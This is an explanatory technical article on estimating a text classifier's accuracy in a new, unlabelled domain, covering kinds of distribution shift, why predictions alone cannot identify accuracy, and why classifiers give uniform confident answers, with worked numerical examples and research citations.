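# Validating a text classifier in a new domain without ground-truth labels

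## What does it mean to validate a text classifier in a new domain?

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam"; other classifiers separate favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, or file research papers by subject. Validating a classifier means finding out how often it is right and what kinds of mistake it makes. This is routine when people have already labelled a batch of similar documents with the right answers. It is much harder when someone runs a classifier built on one body of text on another that nobody has labelled.

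A classifier's source domain is the set of labelled documents on which developers train and first test it. Its target domain is the set of new documents, whose correct labels nobody knows. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language-processing systems perform on unfamiliar data, offers no precise definition of "domain" and applies the word to collections of text that differ in topic or style, such as fiction, government documents and telephone calls. A change of domain is hard to avoid with text because people always find new topics to discuss, as *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) points out. Models that do well on data like their training data frequently do worse on data from elsewhere, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues,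 2023).

### From a document to a class

Most classifiers come from supervised learning. People label each document in a training set with its correct class, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. In the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example with a film review. Their classifier reduces the review to six numbers, including a count of positive words (three), a count of negative words (two) and the logarithm of the review's length. It multiplies each number by a weight, such as 2.5 for the positive word count and −5.0 for the negative word count, then adds the results and a constant to get 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any such sum z into a number between 0 and 1. For this review it gives 0.70, which the classifier reports as a 70% probability that the review is positive.

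A threshold then turns the probability into a class. The review counts as positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but would count as negative at 0.8. This step also discards information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label at a threshold of 0.5. Older systems relied on a person to design their features, while modern neural networks learn their own. A developer can also prompt a large language model for a label. All of these methods take a document and return a class, often with a probability.

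### Measuring the classifier where the answers exist

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out documents, which are labelled documents from the source domain that they kept out of training. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the standard split into a training set, a development set for adjusting the model, and a test set. Developers don't look at the test set until the end, because looking earlier would lead them to overestimate performance. They then compare the classifier's output with the labels that people gave the test documents, called gold labels.

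Suppose a company trains a classifier on customer emails to separate complaints (class A) from everything else (class B). It holds out 1,000 emails, 200 of which its staff have labeled as complaints, and compares the classifier's output with their labels in a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

| | Truly A | Truly B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier assigns A | 190 | 40 | 230 |
| Classifier assigns B | 10 | 760 | 770 |
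| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all documents that get the correct class | (190 + 760) / 1,000 | 95% |
| Precision for A | Share of documents assigned to A that truly belong there | 190 / 230 | 83% |
| Recall for A | Share of true A documents that the classifier assigns to A | 190 / 200 | 95% |
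| False-positive rate for A | Share of true B documents that the classifier wrongly assigns to A | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Prevalence of A | True share of documents that belong to A | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Predicted share of A | Share of documents that the classifier assigns to A | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, but the difference between them is important. The classifier missed 10 complaints and wrongly labelled 40 other emails as complaints, so its predicted share is three points higher than the prevalence. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) call using the predicted share as an estimate of prevalence "classify and count", and note that the estimate tends to inherit the classifier's bias. Someone who has only unlabelled documents can compute the predicted share, but none of the other figures in the table.

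Precision depends on how common complaints are, but recall and the false-positive rate do not, because each uses a single column of the confusion matrix. Suppose another 1,000 emails contain only 20 complaints, and the classifier keeps its 95% recall and 5% false-positive rate. It finds 19 complaints and wrongly flags 49 other emails, so its precision drops from 83% to 28%.

Accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, 100 of which are about a particular company's pies, and a classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie". It has 99.99% accuracy but zero recall for pie tweets. Near-uniform predictions, which give almost every document the same class, can therefore be almost entirely correct and still miss everything the user was looking for.

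### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a classifier reports for the class it chose. The film review above was labeled "positive" with 70% confidence; an email with a 10% probability of being a complaint would go into class B with 90% confidence. These figures are useful to the extent that they match how often the classifier is correct. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) give the standard definition that a model is well calibrated if a fraction p of all its predictions with confidence p are correct. Of 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, 900 should be right. They add that modern language models tend to be overconfident, with substantially fewer than 90% of answers correct when confidence is above 90%.

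Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the collection of documents. González and colleagues observe that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two collections with different class proportions. Suppose that of every 100 company emails with a score of 0.9 for class A, 90 are complaints. Complaints then fall from 20% of the mail to 2%, but both complaints and other emails are written as before. For the same total volume of mail, the 90 complaints at that score fall to 9, while the 10 other emails increase to about 12. The classifier still gives these emails a score of 0.9, but only about 42% of them are complaints.

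A classifier's confidence can far exceed its accuracy in a new domain. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text on nine topic domains and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on each of the ten. The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts a probability within 0.05 of 0 or 1, but it was right on only 69% of those. It labeled 3,019 of the 5,000 human-written texts as machine-written with near certainty. Shen and colleagues could count these errors because they knew the origin of every text.

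### Three kinds of shift

Source and target documents can differ in several ways, which statisticians group by what changes and what stays the same. Below, x is a document's content and y is its correct class.

Label shift is a change in the class proportions, p(y), with no change in the distribution of documents within each class, p(x|y). For example, if a product's quality drops, the share of negative reviews might double while the negative reviews themselves read as they did before. González and colleagues call this "prior probability shift" and list seven other names for it.

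Under covariate shift, the mix of documents, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given a document's content, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, an online shop's reviews might go from mostly about books to mostly about electronics, while a review with the same text remains as likely to be favourable as before.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between a text's content and its correct label. If a shop used to count three-star reviews as positive and now counts them as negative, the correct label for those reviews changes even though their text doesn't. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions job titles and diagnostic criteria for mental illness as other categories that change.

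Real domain changes seldom fit one definition neatly. When a company switches from classifying emails to classifying forum posts, the length and tone of the text change, the share of complaints probably changes, and staff may disagree about whether a sarcastic post is a complaint. González and colleagues say that even the condition that defines label shift, an unchanged p(x|y), is hard to verify in practice.

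All three terms describe the data and its labels, whereas generalisation failure describes a classifier whose rule worked in the source domain but gives systematically wrong answers in the target domain. A shift does not always cause generalisation failure. For example, a classifier trained on book reviews may handle electronics reviews well if it relies on words such as "excellent" and "awful", but badly if it relies on words such as "gripping", which praise a novel but mean little in a review of a toaster.

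### A jump from 0.1% to 5%

A medical example shows how these possibilities can be hard to tell apart. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a classifier that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on the previous year's images, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. At a clinic, it flags roughly 0.1% of patients for several months. Then in January, it flags 5% of patients from the past week.

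The classifier is fixed, so the images must have changed. Lipton and colleagues ask whether its predictions are still accurate and what the real rate of pneumonia is now. One explanation is an outbreak, where more patients have pneumonia but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. This is called label shift. Lipton and colleagues suspect the true rate would then be even higher than 5%, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare should lean towards "healthy" on ambiguous images.

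But the clinic might also have bought a new X-ray machine over Christmas, whose images have a slightly different contrast that the classifier mistakes for signs of disease. The true rate could still be 0.1%. Out of every 1,000 patients, the classifier would flag 50, and at least 49 of them would be healthy. A change in the diagnostic criteria could not have caused the jump by itself, because the classifier's output depends only on the images, and a new definition of pneumonia doesn't change those. It could, however, make many of the old answers wrong without changing the predicted share.

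When a clinic's classifier reports more disease, the clinic needs to know whether there is an outbreak, which calls for more beds, or whether the classifier is misreading new images, which calls for a new classifier. Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without assumptions about how the data changed. They assume label shift because diseases cause symptoms, and this assumption lets them correct the estimate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also addresses how to judge an image classifier on a target domain without correct labels, but it assumes covariate shift. Both assumptions come from outside the classifier's predictions.

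### Ninety-five per cent complaints

The company with the complaints classifier faces the same problem in text. On the company's own emails, the classifier has 95% recall for class A and a 5% false-positive rate. The company then runs it on 10,000 posts that nobody has labelled, from a public forum about its products. The classifier labels 9,500 of them as complaints, nearly all with high confidence.

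The output may be right, or close to it. People who are content with a product rarely post about it on a forum, so the corpus could consist almost entirely of complaints. The predicted share of 95% is consistent with this, because a classifier with 95% recall would flag 95% of a corpus that contained only complaints.

The other reading is that the classifier has failed to generalise. Perhaps customers who complained by email wrote bluntly, while most other emails were polite, and the classifier learned to treat bluntness as a sign of a complaint. Nearly all the forum posts are blunt. If complaints make up 20% of the forum posts, as they did of the emails, then at least 7,500 of the 9,500 posts labelled A are not complaints.

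## Why can the predictions alone not show whether the world or the model has changed?

The company's only new figure for the forum is that the classifier put 95% of the posts in class A. That figure depends on what share of the posts are complaints and on how often the classifier puts complaints and other posts in class A.

### One number, three unknowns

Every post that the classifier assigns to A is either a complaint or a false alarm. The complaints it finds make up a share of all posts equal to recall times prevalence. The false alarms make up a share equal to the false-positive rate times the share of posts that are not complaints. Adding the two gives:

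predicted share = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

For the company's emails this is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23, which matches the 23% in the confusion matrix.

The predicted share can be too low in one collection and too high in another even when the error rates stay the same. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) gives an example of a classifier that detects sentences expressing a particular value, with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both manifestos and news. It flags 11.3% of sentences in manifestos, where the true share is 14%, and 7.7% in news, where the true share is 6%.

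On the forum, the company knows only the left-hand side of the equation, the predicted share. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, where the predicted share is the proportion of people who test positive. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the equation has three unknown parameters and the data supply only one piece of information. Many combinations of values therefore fit. Here are two for the 10,000 forum posts.

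| | The forum is all complaints | The classifier has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of A | 100% | 10% |
| Recall for A | 95% | 100% |
| False-positive rate for A | 5% | 94.4% |
| Complaints found | 9,500 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8,500 |
| Predicted share of A | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 15% |

In the first case, the world has changed and the classifier works as well as it did on the emails. In the second, complaints are rarer than in the emails, and the classifier flags almost everything.

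When a classifier puts nearly every post in one class, its accuracy is close to the prevalence of that class. The 9,500 class A predictions are correct only for posts that are complaints, and the other 500 predictions can move accuracy at most five percentage points from the prevalence of complaints. If 60% of the posts are complaints, for example, accuracy is between 55% and 65%. The company ran the classifier to find out how many posts are complaints, but it would already need a rough idea of that number to judge whether the classifier is right.

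If the company assumes that the old recall and false-positive rate still apply, prevalence is the only unknown in the equation, and the solution is 100%. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) states that this step assumes label shift, meaning that documents within each class look as they did before. Lewis and Torgerson warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested.

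The predicted share can sometimes show that the old rates are wrong. If recall is still 95% and the false-positive rate is still 5%, the share must fall between 5% and 95%, apart from sampling error. If the classifier had flagged 98% of the posts, the equation would give an impossible prevalence of 103%. Lewis and Torgerson note that such a result means the assumed rates are wrong for the population. But a result inside the range doesn't confirm the rates, as the second column of the table shows.

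If recall and the false-positive rate are equal, the predicted share doesn't depend on prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to this, involving an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, so poor quality alone could never trigger it. The cause was a design fault rather than a change of domain, but the case shows that the predicted share can be zero even when there are many real cases.

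### What the texts add

Besides the percentage, the company has the full text of every post and the classifier's confidence in each answer. The confidence scores add no independent evidence about the true labels, because the classifier computes them from the text.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst who knows the complete distribution of documents and labels in the source domain, p_s(x, y), and the complete distribution of documents in the target domain, p_t(x). The analyst lacks only p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given a target document's content.

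A classifier's accuracy in the target domain is identifiable if only one value is compatible with everything the analyst knows. Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, for an arbitrary classifier, this holds if and only if the available information and assumptions leave a single possible p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given the input in the target domain. They conclude that finding the accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that domain.

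One direction of the proof is simple. If only one set of label probabilities is possible, the analyst can calculate the classifier's error rate by averaging the probability that its answer is wrong over all target documents.

For the other direction, suppose two sets of label probabilities remain possible for a forum with equal numbers of short and long posts. Under the first set, 90% of short posts and 50% of long posts are complaints. Under the second, 50% of short posts and 90% of long posts are. In their proof, Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that, wherever the two sets differ, picks a label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. Here it would label long posts as complaints and short posts as non-complaints. Its accuracy would be 30% under the first set and 70% under the second, even though the posts and predictions are the same.

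A classifier's accuracy can still be certain in some of these cases. A classifier that labels all these posts A is 70% accurate under both sets, because the differences between them cancel and leave the same overall prevalence. Such a classifier's accuracy equals the prevalence, so it differs between any two possible labellings with different prevalences. The company's classifier is close to this case.

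A classifier's performance can change even when the texts in the target domain look exactly like those in the source. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, observe that an analyst who saw identical document distributions would naturally estimate no change in performance. But the documents' labels could still have changed arbitrarily, for example because the company adopted a new definition of a complaint.

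### One word, two accuracies

Assumptions about the shift can provide the missing label probabilities, but different assumptions give different probabilities. Garg and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, and a classifier that checks for a single word also illustrates it.

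In the source domain, half the documents belong to class A and half to class B. The word "refund" appears in 90% of A documents and 30% of B documents. The classifier labels a document A if it contains "refund" and B otherwise. It correctly labels 90% of A documents and 70% of B documents, so its accuracy is 80%. In the target domain, "refund" appears in 78% of documents, up from 60% in the source.

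Suppose first that this is label shift. The word still appears in 90% of A documents and 30% of the rest, so the prevalence π of A must satisfy 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78, which gives π = 0.8. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

Now suppose the change is covariate shift, so a document with "refund" has the same chance of belonging to A as before. In the source, 45% of all documents had the word and belonged to A, and 15% had it and belonged to B, so that chance is 45/60, or 75%. Another 5% lacked the word and belonged to A, and 35% lacked it and belonged to B, so a document without the word has a 35/40, or 87.5%, chance of belonging to B. Accuracy in the target is therefore 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%.

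For 10,000 target documents, the two assumptions give these counts:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "refund", truly A | 7,200 | 5,850 |
| Contain "refund", truly B | 600 | 1,950 |
| Lack "refund", truly A | 800 | 275 |
| Lack "refund", truly B | 1,400 | 1,925 |
| Total that contain "refund" | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Prevalence of A | 80% | 61.25% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 77.75% |

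The analyst can see only how many texts contain the word and how many don't, and these totals are the same in both columns. One assumption implies that accuracy is higher than in the source domain, and the other implies that it is lower. Without either assumption, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The gap between the estimates under label shift and covariate shift widens as the predictions become more uniform. If "refund" appeared in 90% of target documents, label shift would imply a prevalence of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, while covariate shift would imply 68.75% and 76.25%.

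### Why more unlabelled documents do not help

A larger sample can't show which of the two explanations in the first table is right, because both imply a predicted share of 95%. It would only measure that share more precisely. If the 10,000 forum posts are a random sample from a much larger forum, the predicted share is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and a million posts would reduce that margin to about 0.04 points.

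*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result that holds even with unlimited unlabelled documents. It studies classifiers that return a set of plausible classes for each document, such as {A}, {B} or {A, B}. Returning every class would always include the right one but would be useless, so a good method keeps the sets small while including the right class often enough.

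Their Proposition 2 compares two target domains that have the same documents but different labels. Suppose the company wants its sets to include "complaint" for at least 90% of true complaints. On the forum, 10% of posts are blunt complaints like those in the emails, and another 30% are sarcastic posts that the classifier scores as unlike complaints. None of the sarcastic posts are complaints in one possible version of the forum, and all of them are in the other.

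In the second forum, sarcastic posts make up three quarters of all complaints. Even if the method catches every blunt complaint, it must include "complaint" in the sets for about 87% of sarcastic posts to reach the 90% target. Because the posts in the two forums are identical, a method without target labels has to treat the first forum the same way. These inclusions are all unnecessary in the first forum, and they add at least 0.26 classes to the average set.

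More posts would give a better estimate of how common sarcasm is, but it is equally common in both forums. The forums differ only in whether sarcastic posts are complaints, which unlabeled posts can't show. Han and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where all 180 pairs of outputs from label-free methods were identical across the two domains. Their proposition is about sets of classes rather than accuracy, but the same information is missing, and they calculate how many target labels would supply it.

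*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example of the same problem. A learner must decide which of two coordinates to use for classifying points in the target domain, but no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can determine which is right. In the company's emails, bluntness and descriptions of a fault might nearly always occur together, so a rule based on either would fit. If many forum posts are blunt but describe no fault, the unlabelled posts show that the two features no longer reliably occur together, but not which one still goes with complaints.

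A person could often tell which has changed by reading some of the posts. But deciding whether each post is a complaint is labelling, even if they never record the answers.

### The earlier result on learning

These results build on *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), which examines when an algorithm can learn a good classifier for a target domain from labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Estimating an existing classifier's accuracy is a slightly different task, but both require information about the target labels.

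One example from Ben-David and colleagues uses evenly spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points form the source domain and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the target domain and all have label 1. As the spacing shrinks, the two domains become almost indistinguishable by their distance measure. A simple cut-off rule can classify either domain perfectly on its own, but the best rule for the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

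Covariate shift holds here because it only requires a point that occurs in both domains to have the same label probabilities in each, and no point occurs in both. Long documents are also rarely identical, so analysts can infer little about new documents from the assumption that identical documents keep the same labels, unless they also assume that similar documents have similar labels.

Ben-David and colleagues turn the example into a proof by giving the target points two possible labellings, all 1 or all 0. Both satisfy covariate shift, and the learner receives the same data under either. Any classifier's error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, a classifier that labels every target point 1 has an error rate of 0% under the first labelling and 100% under the second.

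They also show that covariate shift does not guarantee that learning succeeds, even when a single rule works well in both domains. Earlier work had shown that learning can succeed if such a rule exists and the unlabelled distributions are similar. The analyst can check the similarity from the documents alone, but needs target labels to check whether such a rule exists.

### Are real shifts this bad?

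The proofs allow target labels to vary in ways that may never occur. A complaint is still a complaint when a customer posts it on a forum. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) argue in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the true labelling is never the worst case, because nobody chooses it to defeat a particular classifier. They note that if it were the worst case, classifiers would have exactly 0% accuracy in new domains.

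They accept that no method can bound the error without assumptions. Their proposal is to assume that the true labels are no more hostile to the classifier than the most hostile simple alternative. To find that alternative, they train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first on source documents and disagree with it as often as possible on target documents. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the bound is:

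target error ≤ source error + disagreement on target − disagreement on source

Suppose the company's classifier has a 5% error rate on emails, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of emails and 85% of forum posts. This pattern could arise if the critic relies on descriptions of faults and the classifier relies on bluntness. The bound on the forum error is 87%, so accuracy could be as low as 13%. If the critic that disagreed most on posts did so on only 8% of them, and still on 3% of emails, the bound would be 10%. The company would then have some reason to trust the output, provided the assumption about critics holds.

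Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. Some of the models were trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make source and target data hard to tell apart inside the model. For the other models, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts when the critics used the classifier's output scores. Four earlier methods, which estimate accuracy from confidence, overestimated it for 70% to 88% of the same shifts. The bound was more cautious and therefore less precise, differing from the true accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 points for the earlier methods. For the domain-adversarial models, it held only 75% of the time, which Rosenfeld and Garg had expected because such training limits how far a critic can disagree.

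This is good evidence that real shifts often have usable structure, although it comes from images, not text. *ODD* (2025) tries to use more of that structure by training the critic to agree with the classifier more often where source and target data overlap, which gives a tighter bound.

Chen and colleagues instead assume what they call sparse joint shift. The class proportions and a few features may change together, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given the class and the changed features. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Departures rise in some states and fall in others, but among customers with the same location and outcome, the other features are distributed as before. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can identify this kind of shift if the remaining features differ enough between classes. On real datasets with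 natural shifts, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

The assumption is harder to defend for the company's forum because moving from email to forum posts changes more than a few features.

Han and colleagues' experiments show how much the results can depend on the particular shift. They compared a single cut-off for all classes with a separate cut-off for each class, both set using only source labels. On corrupted versions of familiar images, separate cut-offs raised the share of correct answers included for the worst-served class from 39% to 67%. When they moved a system for recognising human actions to a dataset from a different sensor, separate cut-offs raised that share only from 0% to 0.1%. They could not have predicted from the source cut-offs alone which result they would get.

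## Why would a classifier give almost every document the same confident answer?

The harmless reason is that nearly all the documents belong to one class. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators judged 454 of 500 Bengali social media comments not hateful and 465 not sarcastic. An accurate classifier would therefore answer "no" more than 90% of the time for each label.

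High confidence can also be justified. Suppose 95% of the forum posts are complaints, written just like the complaints in the company's emails, where only 20% of messages were complaints. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 on an email meant odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds of a complaint are 1 to 4 in the emails and 19 to 1 on the forum, which is 76 times higher. The same text on the forum therefore has odds of 684 to 1, or a 99.9% chance of being a complaint, so the classifier's score of 0.9 is too low.

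All the other causes are failures, and several can occur at once. The simplest is that the classifier ignores its input. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) turned rows of US income data into sentences, used language models to encode the sentences as lists of numbers, and trained classifiers on these to predict which people earned over $50,000. Many of these classifiers gave every person the same answer, but classifiers with the same settings did not when trained on the original table. This failure also appears in the source domain, so the company can rule it out because its classifier gave both answers on the emails and was usually right.

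### Shortcuts that stop varying

A shortcut is a feature that appears with a class in the training data but doesn't determine whether a document belongs to that class. Yang and colleagues give the example "Jonny's movies are great", where "great" makes the sentence positive but a model may also learn to treat "Jonny" as a sign of positive sentiment. Verma (2026) points out in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that when a shortcut and the real criterion fit the training data equally well, the algorithm will learn whichever is easier to extract.

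Suppose the company's classifier starts from −3, adds 5 if a text is blunt and adds 1 if it describes a fault. The sigmoid function then turns the sum into a probability of being a complaint:

| | Describes a fault | Describes no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 95% | 88% |
| Polite | 12% | 5% |

A classifier that relies mostly on tone works on emails if the complaints are blunt and the rest are polite. If every forum post is blunt, it labels every post a complaint with 88% or 95% confidence. It would label every post "not a complaint" with the same confidence on a forum whose moderators insist on politeness. Whether a post describes a fault still affects the score, but never enough to change the label.

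McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models that decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. In a standard training set, they found 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut "answer yes if the first sentence contains all the words of the second" and only 261 that contradicted it. Their test set had 30,000 pairs that all had this overlap, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". Four models that had scored well on the standard test answered "yes" nearly every time, so they were almost perfect on the first half and mostly below 10% accuracy on the second. McCoy and colleagues designed the test to defeat the shortcut, so it shows how the failure works but not how often it happens in practice.

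A shortcut the classifier learned in training can also be missing from the new domain. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a contest to distinguish human-written from AI-written solutions to problems. All the training problems were mathematical, but 84% of the test problems came from other fields, mainly business. One feature recorded whether a solution contained the heading "Final Answer", which one AI model tended to use. The feature had a value in 93.6% of training cases and in none of the test cases. Such a feature adds the same amount to every test document's score, so it no longer helps distinguish the classes, and the label depends on the classifier's constant term and its weaker features.

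Condrey's first classifier scored a macro F1 of 0.97 on held-out training data but only 0.69 on the test. Macro F1 is the average over classes of each class's F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Condrey removed the dead features and added seven measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words used only once, that have a value for any text. The new measures raised the score by 0.172 on the held-out training data but by only 0.009 on the test. A feature can therefore have a value for every document in the target domain and still improve classification there only slightly.

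A classifier's most predictive features may be the least reliable in a new domain. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the features that best separated human from AI text within a dataset were also the most sensitive to changes in domain, formatting and length.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains why a classifier trained only on emails may not detect that forum posts are unfamiliar. If all the training data come from one domain, features that mark the domain are the same in every class and don't help to separate the classes. Training tends to compress the network's internal representation down to the features that do, so the representation may contain no trace of the difference between an email and a forum post. The evidence comes from images, and the effect was weaker where the images within each class varied a lot.

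### A threshold set for other documents

A classifier can weigh the evidence in each text correctly and still give nearly all of them the wrong label, because its scores also reflect how common each class was in training. Suppose complaints made up 1% of the training emails, and a certain wording is ten times as common in complaints as in other emails. The odds that an email with this wording is a complaint are then 10 to 99, so the classifier is justified in labeling it "not a complaint" with 91% confidence. On a forum where half the posts are complaints, the odds for the same wording are 10 to 1, which means a 91% chance that the post is a complaint. The classifier will still label it "not a complaint" with 91% confidence. If most complaints on the forum contain evidence of about this strength, the classifier will miss most of them.

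A threshold can also stop working because the scores change. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors of AI-written text so that each flagged at most 5% of human texts in a development set. With the same thresholds, the detectors flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human texts in another benchmark. The proportion of AI texts doesn't affect these rates, which count only human texts, so the human texts' scores must have differed between the two datasets.

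*READER* (2026) favored rival detectors by choosing, for each one, the single threshold that made it most accurate on the whole test set, but several still scored below 50% in particular domains. Sampling error explains some variation, but far too little to account for a rise from 5% to 30%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, calculates that a threshold meant to flag 1% of human passages can flag anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6% if it is based on 391 such passages.

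### Documents that fit no class

Most classifiers must assign one of their classes to a document even when none applies. A classifier with several classes usually computes a raw score z for each and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes. The probabilities always add up to 100%.

A news classifier might have three classes: sport, politics and business. An article about an election might get raw scores of −1 for sport, 2 for politics and 0 for business, which softmax turns into 84% for politics. A recipe might get −8 for sport, −11 for politics and −10 for business. All three scores are very low, but softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the classifier labels the recipe "sport" with 84% confidence. On a cookery site, it may put most pages in the same class just because that class's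 score is less low than the others.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence can go much higher in a common type of neural network, whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class's raw score is a linear function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant).

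If you keep multiplying an input by larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest raw score and the others grows linearly with the input's distance from the origin. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues show that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that last region. This holds even for inputs that don't resemble any training example.

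They also show that the problem comes from the type of network. In a radial basis function network, which scores inputs by their closeness to training examples, the probabilities approach an even split between the classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes giving an ordinary network an extra class whose probability is designed to exceed the others' far from the training data.

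The theorem doesn't apply directly to every text classifier, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that images don't meet this condition, since pixel values have a maximum, although they could still construct images that received high confidence. Many text classifiers also limit their inputs, by rescaling each document to a standard size. But a classifier that adds up raw word counts behaves much as the theorem describes. If each word typical of complaints adds 0.5 to the score and each word typical of other emails subtracts 0.5, an email with four more words of the first kind than the second scores 2, which gives 88% confidence that it is a complaint. A forum thread ten times as long with the same mix of words scores 20, which gives almost 100% confidence.

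### Length and format

A classifier can make more errors on short documents even when it averages its evidence instead of adding it up. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) considers detectors that flag a text as AI-written if its average score per token (a word or part of a word) is above a threshold. Averages over fewer tokens vary more. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts lies about 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. At a quarter of the length, the standard deviation doubles, so the same threshold lies only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and flags 12.2% of human texts.

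This calculation assumes that short and long human texts have the same average score, which isn't always true. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of real human texts at 200 tokens, a detector called Binoculars flagged 29% at 10 tokens, while another, based on how predictable the words are, flagged only 1%. Shorter documents can therefore push a classifier towards either class.

Layout can have a similar effect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a detector on control collections of web pages and counted every flagged page as a false positive. The false positives clustered within particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to the sites' templates instead of the writing. If all the documents come from one such site, most of them may get the same wrong label.

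### A prompted model's favourite label

A language model that is prompted for labels, rather than trained on a source domain, may still favour one answer. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, distinguish three reasons. A label's name may be common in the text the model learned from. The examples in the prompt may bias the model, for instance towards the label of the last example. Or the vocabulary of the documents may be associated with one label. Medical notes, for example, contain words that usually occur in writing about illness, so a model that must answer "sick" or "healthy" leans towards "sick" regardless of the patient's condition.

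To measure this third bias, Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J, an early open model, strings of random words in place of tweets and asked it whether each one was hateful. When the words were random English words, it favoured neither answer. When they were drawn at random from a collection of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the collection was almost evenly split between hateful and neutral tweets. It also labelled most of the real tweets hateful. On three tweet-classification tasks where this bias was strong, larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones.

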